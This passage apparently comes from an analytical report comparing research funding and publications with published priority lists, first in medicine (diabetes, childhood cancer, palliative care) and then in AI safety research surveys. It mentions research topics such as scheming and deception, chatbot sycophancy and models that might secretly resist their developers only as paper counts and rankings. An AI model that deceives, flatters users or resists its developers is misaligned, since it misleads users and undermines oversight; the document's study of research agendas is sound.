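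The broad wording may be reasonable. New treatments have to start in a laboratory, and a parent who votes for better treatments may be happy for most of the money to go there. But a match with such a broad question is weak evidence that a funder has listened to anyone, because the same projects would have matched if the funder had never seen the list.

In type 1 diabetes, patients and researchers asked different questions under the same theme. Boddy, Cowan and colleagues (2017), in *Does funded research reflect the priorities of people living with type 1 diabetes?*, sorted 859 questions from patients and carers and 172 British research projects into themes and compared them. "Care delivery" was a theme in both. Under it, patients asked why they couldn't get enough blood test strips, and why only some clinics offered good education programmes. Researchers mostly wanted to know why patients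 failed to take their medicines or turn up for eye screening. Comparing the themes alone would have missed this difference between getting services and using them.

They found more genuine agreement elsewhere, as patients and researchers both wanted to know what causes the disease and how to monitor blood sugar better. None of the projects addressed three of the patients' concerns: alternatives to injections, the psychological burden of the disease, and the effects of menstruation and the menopause on blood sugar. The gap on alternatives to injections may be smaller than it looks. Scientists have long tried to make insulin tablets but have struggled because the gut breaks insulin down and absorbs little of it. Only five of the projects came from a drug company's own records, so the search may also have missed some company work. The lack of research on the psychological burden is harder to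 explain away, since Boddy and colleagues also searched the records of social research funders and found no relevant projects from those years.

The funding figures are as hard to interpret as the matches. In the childhood cancer study, a project could count towards several priorities, and the researchers seem to have credited the whole grant to each. The sums for the individual priorities add up to £140 million, £27 million more than the funders awarded. Faster diagnosis was only a secondary aim for nine of the 15 projects counted under it, so the £2.6 million in the table probably overstates what funders spent on it. Bish and colleagues write that the three best-funded priorities took about 80% of the money, but the first alone took 83%, and the three sums together exceed the total awarded. A safer figure is the £18.7 million that went to the 87 projects with no link to the first priority,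 which is the most that funders could have spent purely on the other 22 questions.

The 88% agreement between the two coders does not rule out these problems, since two people can agree that a project fits a priority so broad that it excludes almost nothing. The coders also worked only from the abstracts. In palliative care, *Learnings from a portfolio analysis of the UK's two largest palliative and end of life care research funders* reports that the summaries in funding applications often lacked the information needed to categorise the research.

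### Do better food and toys need research?

A hospital can provide most of what the children put first, such as better food and toys, without a study. The cost would not appear in research grant records, so a zero in the table could mean that hospitals did nothing or that they spent generously on things like new playrooms. A cancer research charity might reasonably agree with the children about what they needed but conclude that research was not the way to provide it.

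Parts of the wish do need research. Open visiting could bring infections to children whose treatment has weakened their immune systems, and a hospital would want to know the size of that risk before changing its rules. Chemotherapy can also alter taste, so a bigger catering budget might not be enough to get children to eat. Such studies would be cheap compared with a drug trial. Eight projects on support for families cost £0.7 million in total, and a similar sum could do a lot for the children's first choice.

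Among the five unfunded priorities, the one on extra medicines seems the clearest research gap, although it ranked only 20th. Spending more on wards would not show whether taking painkillers and laxatives for years causes lasting harm.

Some people ask for research because they want to persuade somebody to spend money. When Boddy and colleagues gathered questions, one person with type 1 diabetes asked for conclusive evidence that giving patients more test strips would cost the health service less than treating the complications of poorly controlled diabetes. This is a legitimate research question, but the person already believed the answer and needed proof to show whoever held the budget.

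Priority Setting Partnerships (PSPs) have often had no plan for handling complaints about services. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) reports that some organisers regretted not having decided in advance what to do with them. The PSP on type 2 diabetes did have a plan, and Diabetes UK, the charity that led it, passed these topics to its own department for the quality of care.

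### Palliative care before and after its list

A PSP on palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in people with life-limiting illnesses, published its priorities in January 2015. Researchers have since mapped grants from before and after that date, which makes this the best available case for seeing whether funding became better aligned with the priorities.

The earlier mapping is Marie Curie's *Does current palliative and end of life care research match the priorities* (2017). Staff at the charity used a public record of £2 billion of British health research active in 2014. Keyword searches found 4,420 grants, and two people compared each abstract with all 83 unanswered questions the PSP had identified. They called a link strong if the question was a primary aim of the grant. In all, 594 grants had some link to at least one question. Nineteen of the 83 questions had no strong link,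 and four of those had no link at all, including the best way to support children when someone close to them is dying or has died. Care for people with dementia received the most funding, at £4.7 million.

The report came out two years after the list, but it covers grants that were active the year before the list, so it provides a baseline. *Addressing the Palliative and End of Life Care Research Priorities of Patients* (Crooks and Best, 2023) mapped grants that started between January 2015 and October 2022 to the top 11 priorities.

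*Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 11 had received some money by then. This does not necessarily show progress, because each of the top ten had already received more than £340,000 through strongly linked grants in 2014 alone.

The first priority was how to provide care outside working hours. In 2014 it had four strongly linked grants worth £517,000 that year, and it ranked ninth of the top ten for funding. None of the four tested a new way of providing such care. Between 2015 and 2022 it received £1.6 million through 11 grants, or about £200,000 a year, less than half the 2014 figure. Bish and colleagues note that it ranked ninth of 11 for direct funding. The difference doesn't show that funding fell, because the two mappings used different records and rules, and a single large grant could account for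 much of it. But there is no sign that being voted the field's most important question brought in more money.

Funding for the field as a whole has grown. Research mainly about the end of life received 0.16% of the health research budget in the 2014 record and 0.23%, or £6.47 million, in 2022. This total is small next to the sums for single questions because it leaves out grants on wider subjects that also bear on palliative care. The share had already risen from 0.08% to 0.16% in the decade before the list, and it rose by another 0.07 percentage points in the following eight years, so the list made no obvious difference to the trend.

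Funding has not led to full answers either. When Hudson and colleagues repeated the priority setting exercise, they checked the original 83 questions against 464 systematic reviews, which had fully answered none of them and partly answered 20. Care for people with dementia, the best-funded question in 2014, rose from 14th place in 2015 to first in 2025. A question about how care can better meet people's needs may be too broad ever to count as answered.

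The new list also shows how much the priorities presented to funders can shift. Adequate pain relief came first in a survey of 626 people, but 20 people at the workshop ranked it 22nd out of 24. A funder that had concentrated on pain relief would look responsive if judged by the survey but out of touch if judged by the top ten. Partly for this reason, the project's advisers with personal experience pressed the organisers to promote all 24 priorities.

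The other mappings cannot show a change over time, as the table sets out.

| Mapping | Research counted | When the priorities emerged | What the dates allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, Boddy and colleagues | 172 projects funded in 2010 and 2011 | Patients were submitting questions in the same two years | A baseline with no follow-up |
| Palliative care, Marie Curie | Grants active in 2014 | January 2015 | A baseline |
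| Palliative care, Crooks and Best | Grants starting from January 2015 to October 2022 | January 2015 | A rough comparison with 2014 |
| Childhood cancer, Bish and colleagues | 452 projects funded from January 2020 to July 2025 | Survey in 2020, journal article in 2023 | Before and after mixed together |

Todhunter-Brown, Campbell and colleagues (2025) mapped published research on myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a long-term illness that causes severe exhaustion. Bish and colleagues say the comparison with the PSP's priorities showed some alignment, but little evidence overall that current research reflects them. Publications appear years after funding, so even a strong response from funders might not have been visible yet.

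### What partnerships did with their lists

Staley and colleagues instead interviewed people about what had happened. In the spring of 2019 they spoke to 20 people who between them were familiar with 25 priority setting partnerships (PSPs). Thirteen had led a PSP, three were patients who had taken part in one, three were researchers, and one was a manager at a public funder.

Some priority lists had led to research. The priority setting partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss counted nine projects on its priorities, including studentships, systematic reviews and a feasibility study. The MS Society, a British charity for people with multiple sclerosis, worked with researchers to plan a clinical trial, which an American charity then paid for. Parkinson's UK noticed that incontinence appeared on several lists and set up a joint call for research with Marie Curie and other charities.

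Other lists did not lead to research. Seven years after the PSP on Lyme disease, no British study had addressed any of its priorities. Doctors disagree about whether the chronic form of the disease exists and how to treat it, and the patient group running the PSP could not recruit any clinical researchers to the steering group. The PSP on cellulitis, a skin infection, had no charity to keep pressing for research, whereas the one on eczema did. By the time a PSP had its top ten, its money had usually run out and its organisers were often exhausted.

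Funders could also misunderstand the questions. A PSP on young people's mental health wanted to know how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. Funders thought the question was about parents' own mental health problems, a subject with plenty of research already. In another case, a funder advertised money for one of a PSP's questions without speaking to anyone involved, and worded the advertisement so badly that no researcher could write a proposal for it.

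A better outcome came from the PSP on childhood disability, which had asked about managing continence problems. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the public body responsible for the JLA, invited bids for a survey of what the health service was doing. Parents helping to write one bid pointed out that such a survey would miss everything families do for themselves. The researchers added this to the bid, won the funding and made two of the parents co-investigators. Anyone mapping grants to priorities would probably have counted the project as a match even without the addition, but families would have learned much less from it.

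Staley and colleagues found that researchers tended to cite a top ten in support of a study they already planned to do. A few researchers said the list had given them the confidence to keep applying for money. The team heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority or dropped a topic because it was missing from a list. Staley and Crowe's longer report of the same interviews, *More Than a Top 10*, suggests that funders too may use priorities to "endorse and legitimise" their existing plans.

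This is suggestive, but three researchers are too few to establish that hardly anyone changes course. Someone who did might not have seen the team's recruitment advertisement. Both interviewers had worked on PSPs for years and had little reason to play down the lists' influence, which makes the finding somewhat more believable.

Some interviewees worried that researchers would present a favourite idea as fitting a broad priority, or claim to address a priority without explaining how. Several charities relied on the patients and carers who review applications to notice this, but didn't know how those reviewers checked such claims. If researchers do this often, a funder's portfolio will appear to move closer to the published priorities even though the research hasn't changed.

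### The NIHR's standing invitation

The NIHR now runs a rolling call, a standing invitation to apply for money to study questions from PSPs. An online list headed *nihr funding opportunities* gives the call the number 22/105, which suggests that it was open by 2022. It has since appeared in several of the institute's programmes. CATCH's *Latest NIHR funding opportunities* (2024) lists it under public health research and under a programme on whether and how treatments work. NIHR's *Research for Patient Benefit March 2025* (2025) welcomes applications on any PSP's priorities, and in July 2026 Fuse's *Funding opportunities* still listed the call under research on care delivery.

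These notices advertise funding, and they show that researchers have had a way to apply for money to study PSP questions for several years, which most of the early partnerships could not offer. They don't show how many researchers have used it, for which questions, or which projects received money.

The NIHR also chooses among the priorities when it issues a call. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* describes a round on palliative care that followed the 2025 list. Of the 24 priorities, the NIHR asked for work on four: dying well at home, the skills that carers need, people with several illnesses, and people who live alone. An earlier round had covered dementia. Care at all hours, ranked first in 2015 and ninth in 2025, was not one of the four, although the suggested topics include access to medicines at any time of day. Most of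 the suggestions are for evaluations of a new service or form of training, so the NIHR narrows a broad priority to a more specific question before any researcher sees it.

Even a full list of awards would leave some doubt about what the call had achieved. In August 2024 the programme on how treatments work was inviting applications on PSP priorities and, separately, on any subject researchers chose. A team with a finished proposal that happened to fit a priority could have sent it to either. An award through the rolling call on PSP priorities would look like a response to patients, though the team might have done the same study anyway.

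### What funders would have paid for without a list

None of these designs shows what would have happened if nobody had published any priorities. For example, dementia dominated the 2014 funding for palliative care in diseases other than cancer, probably because the government had decided in 2012 to increase dementia research. The PSP published its list in 2015. If it had published the list in 2011, a mapping of 2014 grants would have shown a lot of new money for one of its questions, and people could easily have credited the list.

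A before-and-after comparison of funding is more convincing if it includes questions that did not make the priority list, because a general rise in funding should benefit them too. In palliative care, Marie Curie had recorded the funding for all 83 questions in 2014, but Crooks and Best followed up only the top 11. If they had also followed the other 72, they could have checked whether funding for the top priorities grew faster than funding for the rest.

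Luck often decides which question comes tenth in a JLA ranking and which comes eleventh, so investigators could also compare later funding for questions just inside and just outside the top ten, across more than two hundred partnerships. The two groups should be about equally important and equally easy to study, so a difference in funding would probably be due to the published ranking. However, the comparison would measure only the effect of reaching the top ten, because many PSPs also publish the rest of their shortlist and funders can act on that too.

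## Which topics published AI safety papers cover

Most surveys of AI safety research start from published papers, whereas the medical comparisons started from questions that patients and clinicians had ranked. Survey authors sort the papers by topic, identify topics with few papers, and argue that some of those topics deserve more. Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 found different gaps. Much of the difference comes from how the survey authors chose and sorted the papers.

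### Research before and after release

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the work of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and counted 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the team also gathered papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

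AI papers often have dozens of authors at several institutions. The team therefore used fractional authorship, which divides credit for a paper according to where its authors work. If two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. With this adjustment, the 383 safety papers with a company author count as 255, and the 795 with a university author count as 438.

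To find the safety papers, the team first kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation", which removed about half. A language model then read the titles and abstracts of the rest, rejected about two thirds, and put each remaining paper into one of eight categories.

Companies concentrated their research on two of the eight topics, testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), and both grew quickly. Strauss and colleagues describe this as research on models before their release. They found little company work on what happens after release, on policy, or on the safety of AI agents, and they report that only academic researchers now pay attention to bias.

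The categories produced some of this result. The alignment category was labeled "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so every alignment paper counted as research on models before release. The category for risks after release explicitly included sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but several papers on sycophancy were put under alignment or other categories. Each paper could have only one category, so these papers didn't count as research on risks after release, although a study of why chatbots flatter their users is surely relevant to how people experience the product.

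The evidence on testing is also weaker than the summary suggests. The team had two language models estimate what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with AI in use. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35%, with many papers left unclassified. Most testing may well happen in the laboratory, but the results were about the same for companies and universities, so they don't suggest that companies are worse in this respect.

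The team then searched all titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-risk areas. The table shows six of them, with counts adjusted for authorship.

| Area | Some of the search terms | University papers | Company papers | Share that counted as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | misinformation, phishing, spam | 53 | 8 | 38% |
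| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Effects on behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The other two areas were commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring, and disclosure, which included audits and standards. In total, 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) touched on at least one of the eight areas. These percentages are the study's best-known figures.

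Those are shares of all papers on generative AI, including papers on making models faster or better at drawing. The share of safety papers is more relevant, and we can estimate it roughly from the published figures. Multiplying the number of papers in each of the eight areas by the share that counted as safety research gives about 114 papers, or 16% of the 693 safety papers that remain after the adjustment for authorship. This counts a few papers twice because they fall into two areas. Still, if about one safety paper in six deals with a high-risk area, the neglect looks much milder than the 4% figure suggests.

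Accuracy came up in 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers, whereas medicine came up in only 0.6% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers. Customers soon notice when a chatbot makes things up, so companies have a reason to study accuracy.

The search terms also make the counts unreliable, because they can miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. A study of whether a chatbot gives patients safe advice about their medicines would not count as medical unless its title or abstract mentioned a hospital, a clinician or health insurance. A paper that used hospital records to test a new way of training models would count, even if it had nothing to do with safety. The terms for behaviour include "addictive" but not "addiction" or "companion", so it is less surprising that the team found no papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots.

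### What safety researchers present at conferences

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked at conferences rather than institutions. Their main question was whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro had to classify the whole field to answer this question, so their study also describes in detail what safety researchers publish.

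The sample was 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences (four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics). A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass with more detailed instructions removed papers that treated safety as a side issue. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

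The table shows the six largest topics and the four that Silva and Oduro used to measure work on catastrophic risks.

| Topic | What it involves | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
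| Adversarial robustness | Making a model resist inputs designed to fool it | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | Adding filters and other protections | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming and deception | Studying models that mislead people or hide their aims | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities such as hacking | 11 | 0.5% |
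| Control | Limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | Studying how AI could help someone cause biological harm | 1 | under 0.1% |

The last four topics have 28 papers between them, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro conclude that safety researchers' peer-reviewed work almost never covers the catastrophic risks they talk about in public.

How little the papers cover this group of topics depends on which topics it includes. Many people work on scalable oversight because they fear losing control of systems more capable than themselves. The same fear motivates many who work on agent foundations, the theory of how highly capable agents would reason, which has another 37 papers. Adding both topics brings the total to 178 papers, or 8.2%. Each paper was also counted under only one main topic, so a paper on looking inside a model for signs that it was lying could easily have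 gone under interpretability.

The sample probably missed relevant work too. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops, company reports, and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous abilities would probably appear. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their sample because new safety research often appears without peer review. Conference papers alone therefore probably understate the amount of work on catastrophic risks, though it is hard to say by how much.

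The coding seems fairly consistent. When a model from another company repeated the sorting on a sample, the two sets of decisions matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. One of the study's authors checked the cases where the decisions differed, but nobody checked for mistakes that both models might have made.

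Silva and Oduro also recorded the kinds of evidence each paper used, which could be more than one. Automated metrics (scores that a computer calculates) appeared in 93.8% of safety papers. Only about 1% of safety papers studied people, 0.8% examined systems in use, and 0.4% audited a system. The corresponding figures for ethics papers were about 10%, 4.8% and 4.9%.

Some users of research need studies with human participants more than others do. A developer can use automated scores to learn a lot about how often a model obeys harmful requests, but a hospital that wants to know whether a tired doctor would notice that a summary left out an allergy needs a study with doctors.

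### Deskilling and addiction

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, were concerned that people who rely too heavily on chatbots may lose skills they no longer practise or become addicted. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main machine learning and language processing conferences between 2022 and 2025. In 2025, ten of about 18,000 papers dealt with effects on thinking or mental health. They found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction. One proposed a way for online platforms to suggest breaks to users, and the other called for regulation to prevent "digital heroin".

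The search was crude. The published terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", and a paper on whether students learn less when a chatbot helps them might contain none of these. Chalkidis and Søgaard adjusted the terms after looking at the results, but could not check thousands of papers by hand, and they say they care more about the trend than the precise numbers. This seems reasonable, because even if they had missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true figure for 2025 would be about 100 in 18,000, or 0.6%.

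The choice of conferences is a bigger limitation, because plenty of research on these harms is published elsewhere. In the same article, the two researchers describe a survey of more than 300 office workers, from a conference on human-computer interaction, in which people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. They also describe a study in a gastroenterology journal of doctors whose own performance got substantially worse with continued exposure to AI during colonoscopies. The count would leave out the colonoscopy study, although a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system would find it far more useful than most machine learning papers.

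The people who train chatbots do publish at machine learning conferences, though, and they are more likely than gastroenterologists to work out how a chatbot could help with an essay without doing all the thinking. So the count may be a poor measure of how much anyone knows about deskilling, but a better one of how much effort goes into designing models that avoid it.

### Attack and defence

A complaint about AI security research is that researchers are better at breaking systems than at protecting them. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) hand-labelled the papers cited in 16 review articles as attack, defence or neither. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among 21 further surveys, Zhang could calculate a ratio for 15, and the average was 2.15 to 1.

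The ratio of attack papers to defence papers cited in the 16 reviews depends heavily on which reviews are included. Counting duplicates, the reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.4 to 1. A review of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, and excluding it lowers the ratio to 1.1. A review of defences that come with a mathematical guarantee cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, and excluding it raises the ratio to 1.9.

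The ratio of attack papers to defence papers also varies by venue. Among papers from security conferences, those on attacks were about twice as common as those on defences. At the four machine learning conferences in Silva and Oduro's sample, defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers among those that Zhang labelled.

Even the labels "attack" and "defence" depend on whose side one takes. Zhang counted techniques for evading facial recognition as attacks because they defeat an AI system, and the review on this subject supplies 48 of the attack papers. That label makes sense to a company that runs the cameras, but a person who doesn't want strangers to identify them in the street would call the same techniques defences.

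The right ratio of attacks to defences isn't obvious, and Zhang does not argue for equal numbers. One good defence could stop the attacks in dozens of papers. Researchers also need to know how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field might reasonably produce more attacks. Zhang replies that researchers have studied some kinds of attack for many years, and that the gap widened as the field grew. This is a fair point about those areas, but it doesn't show that developers lack usable defences. Companies often keep their protections secret, while outsiders who break a system have good reason to publish. Where developers do lack usable defences, it may be because the known ones are too slow or expensive to run, and then another proposal might not help much.

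### Has existential risk crowded out everything else?

Strauss and colleagues attribute the lack of research on AI in use to commercial incentives and to concern with existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They argue that this concern leads researchers to treat the model itself as the danger and to put speculative future harms before present ones. But Silva and Oduro found that hardly any safety papers, only 28, are about catastrophe, which is fewer than one might expect if existential risk had dominated the research agenda.

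The samples differ, but this is only a limited explanation. Strauss and colleagues included research that Anthropic and OpenAI published only on their own websites, which Silva and Oduro's sample would miss. However, after the adjustment for authorship, these two companies account for only 126 of the 1,527 company papers on generative AI. Their share of citations is larger, at over a fifth of the company total.

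Counts of alignment papers depend on how alignment is defined. Strauss and colleagues included both making AI "functional, helpful, and harmless" and studying deception and the pursuit of power. A paper on teaching a chatbot to follow instructions would therefore go into the same category as a paper on whether it might secretly resist its developers. Silva and Oduro separated the two kinds of work and found 398 papers on alignment training but only 14 on scheming and deception, so a large increase in alignment research can include very little research on catastrophic risks.

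A paper's topic is also weak evidence of why someone wrote it. A researcher who fears that a future AI will deceive its makers might spend years studying the internal workings of small models and never mention catastrophe in her abstracts. Silva and Oduro would count her papers under interpretability, but Strauss and colleagues could still be right that worry about existential risk shaped her career.

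Neither study included questions for researchers about their motives, so neither can show why alignment research grew. The figures would fit equally well if companies had only wanted chatbots that people would pay to use, because that would also have increased alignment research.

Disagreement about what counts as safety affects every comparison of this kind. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics and found that the two groups of researchers seldom work together. They used a broad definition of safety that included making ordinary models more reliable. Silva and Oduro later compared this classification with their own for papers in both samples. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as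 general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

Using a broad definition of AI safety, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, that they had found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images or wrongly labelled data that lead a model to make mistakes. They concluded that much of safety research addresses immediate, practical problems. This need not contradict what Strauss and colleagues found, because a problem can be immediate without anyone having studied it in a real workplace. For example, a researcher can make a model better at reading blurred scans without finding out what radiologists do with its answers.

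### From a low count to a mismatch

A low count of published papers is weak evidence of a mismatch if much of the research is private. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that several institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a steep fall at Google DeepMind, and they cite press reports that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons. Their count also excludes system cards, in which companies describe how they tested a new model.

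Chalkidis and Søgaard examined company documents for models from seven developers. Bias, illegal content, cyberattacks and weapons came up regularly, while deskilling and addiction received very little attention. Conference papers also give these two harms little attention, but they differ from company documents on dangerous abilities. Silva and Oduro found only 11 conference papers on testing for such abilities, yet note that the safety frameworks of the leading developers concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

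A developer deciding whether to release a model may therefore have evidence that nobody else has seen. A hospital or regulator making a decision about the same model would have to rely on what the developer chose to publish. A mismatch can exist for one group of research users and not for another, and counting published papers cannot show which groups are affected.

Counting papers by topic can also undervalue general methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers have used autoencoders, networks that learn a compact description of data, both to understand bias in a model and to find recognisable concepts inside it. A better autoencoder might help with discrimination, deception and medical errors, although a paper introducing one might mention none of them. Interpretability is the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's sample, so how much a topic count undervalues that research depends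 largely on whether interpretability delivers such benefits.

This argument is reasonable, but it could justify almost any research, including the laboratory work on childhood cancer. Only 2% of the interpretability papers in Silva and Oduro's sample mention harm to people or social groups. This figure leaves out papers that mention only catastrophic risk, so it understates how many mention any danger. But showing that the research meets a need would require finding developers or regulators who had used it to make a decision.

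A small share of papers may also be enough to answer a question. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a particular model leaves drug allergies out of its summaries. One careful study in a few hospitals could answer this, even if 200 papers on medical AI in general might not. But companies replace their models far more often than doctors replace their drugs, and an answer about one model may not hold for its successor, so the hospital may need another study next year.

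Shares can also mislead when a field is growing fast. In Silva and Oduro's sample, research on understanding how models work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, even though the number of papers on it rose from 19 to about 417.

A paper on a relevant topic may still not answer the question its users need answered, as happened with diabetes care. For example, a paper on summarising hospital records counts as medical even if it doesn't report how many allergies the summaries left out.

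None of the four surveys had a list of questions ranked by users of research. Strauss and colleagues chose their high-risk areas partly from lawsuits and companies' own statements about risk. Chalkidis and Søgaard pointed to public debate and to a survey of online posts in which therapy and companionship were the most common uses of chatbots. Silva and Oduro began with the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's theory about whom Western societies treat as fully human, and said in advance which results would count against it. Zhang began with the goal of making AI systems secure.

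These are sensible ways to choose what to look for, and some draw on the experience of people whom AI has affected. But they leave the authors to decide what research those people need. Families who sue a chatbot company after a teenager harms himself may want the company to change its product and have no interest in another study of why it was dangerous. A regulator who needs to know whether a developer's tests would have revealed a serious fault might look for research on external audits. Silva and Oduro found 13 papers on auditing and third-party evaluation. The regulator might consider that far too few, or might need only one.

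## Who draws up lists of AI safety questions, and how the lists compare with research

An investigator can show a mismatch only by comparing research with a list of needs that somebody made independently of it. A list taken from published papers will match those papers whether or not they help anyone, and a list made by searching for topics that researchers have neglected will always show a gap.

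The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has published a list of research questions for specialists in many disciplines. The questions fall under two problems: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The institute explains in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates. This is a sensible way to choose projects, but it means that any lack of overlap between the list and recent papers would reflect only how the institute made its selection.

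Lists of priorities for medical research come from people who have an illness or treat it, and few of them have a stake in which trials get published. The lists for AI safety come from experts, officials, state committees and records of past harm, and some of these lists are much more independent of the research than others.

### Experts rate their own field

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the parts of the field they knew and rated only the areas within them, so most areas received only a few ratings.

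Respondents rated importance by how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving an area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, for a maximum score of 25. The table shows some of the 76 areas that had enough ratings to rank.

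| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
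| 15 | Controlling models that may not be trustworthy | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models so that nobody can steal them | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 60 | Working out what individual parts of a network do | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 76 | Analysing the mathematics of how training reduces a model's errors | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have come third if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5. The broad pattern is more believable, with tests for dangerous abilities ranking high and the general theory of how networks learn ranking low.

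Multiplying the ratings can put a less important area above a more important one. If area A scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and area B scores 3 and 4, A gets 10 points and B gets 12. Access control would have tied for third on importance alone, but it ranked 44th, far below the control of untrusted models, which respondents thought was less important but easier to advance. The numbers assigned to the answers also affect the order. If the same answers had been scored from 0 to 4, access control would have ranked 48th.

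Participants in a Priority Setting Partnership (PSP) rank questions by how much they matter to them, and nobody asks them what $10 million would achieve. O'Brien and colleagues wrote mainly for funders, and a funder with $10 million does need to know that. They also listed the important but difficult areas separately and recommended larger, longer programmes for them. But a company that needs to know whether thieves could copy its model needs the answer just as much if finding it takes ten years. Comparing the combined scores with published research would therefore confuse what people need with what is quick to study.

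The survey is also far from independent of the research. O'Brien and colleagues took most of their areas from recent literature, especially a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of language models, and revised them after talking to about 15 experts. They mainly invited people who had written the papers they chose as examples of each area. Because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own specialities. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, one worked for a government.

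O'Brien and colleagues left policy and social research out of their survey from the start, and later dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability. These included all 20 areas under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, one of which was methods of auditing AI. The survey therefore provides no evidence on how experts would rank research on auditing, which a regulator may need. The researchers suggest involving the public in future versions.

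Despite these problems, the ranking differs from what researchers publish. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability was the largest topic among conference papers, and that hardly any papers covered testing for dangerous abilities or scheming and deception. Survey respondents ranked those last two topics near the top, and two central parts of interpretability 55th and 60th. However, they disagreed sharply about the one in 60th place, and they ranked research on whether interpretability methods work 13th.

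The survey asked experts what extra money would achieve, so an area could score well because it had hardly any research, or badly because it already had hundreds of papers. The difference between the scores and the number of papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts neglect the topics they value. Companies also run many tests for dangerous abilities without publishing them as conference papers. Still, the comparison suggests that some experts would spend the next grant outside the field's most popular topics.

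### A consensus without a ranking

Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society, so some work for organisations that make deployment decisions.

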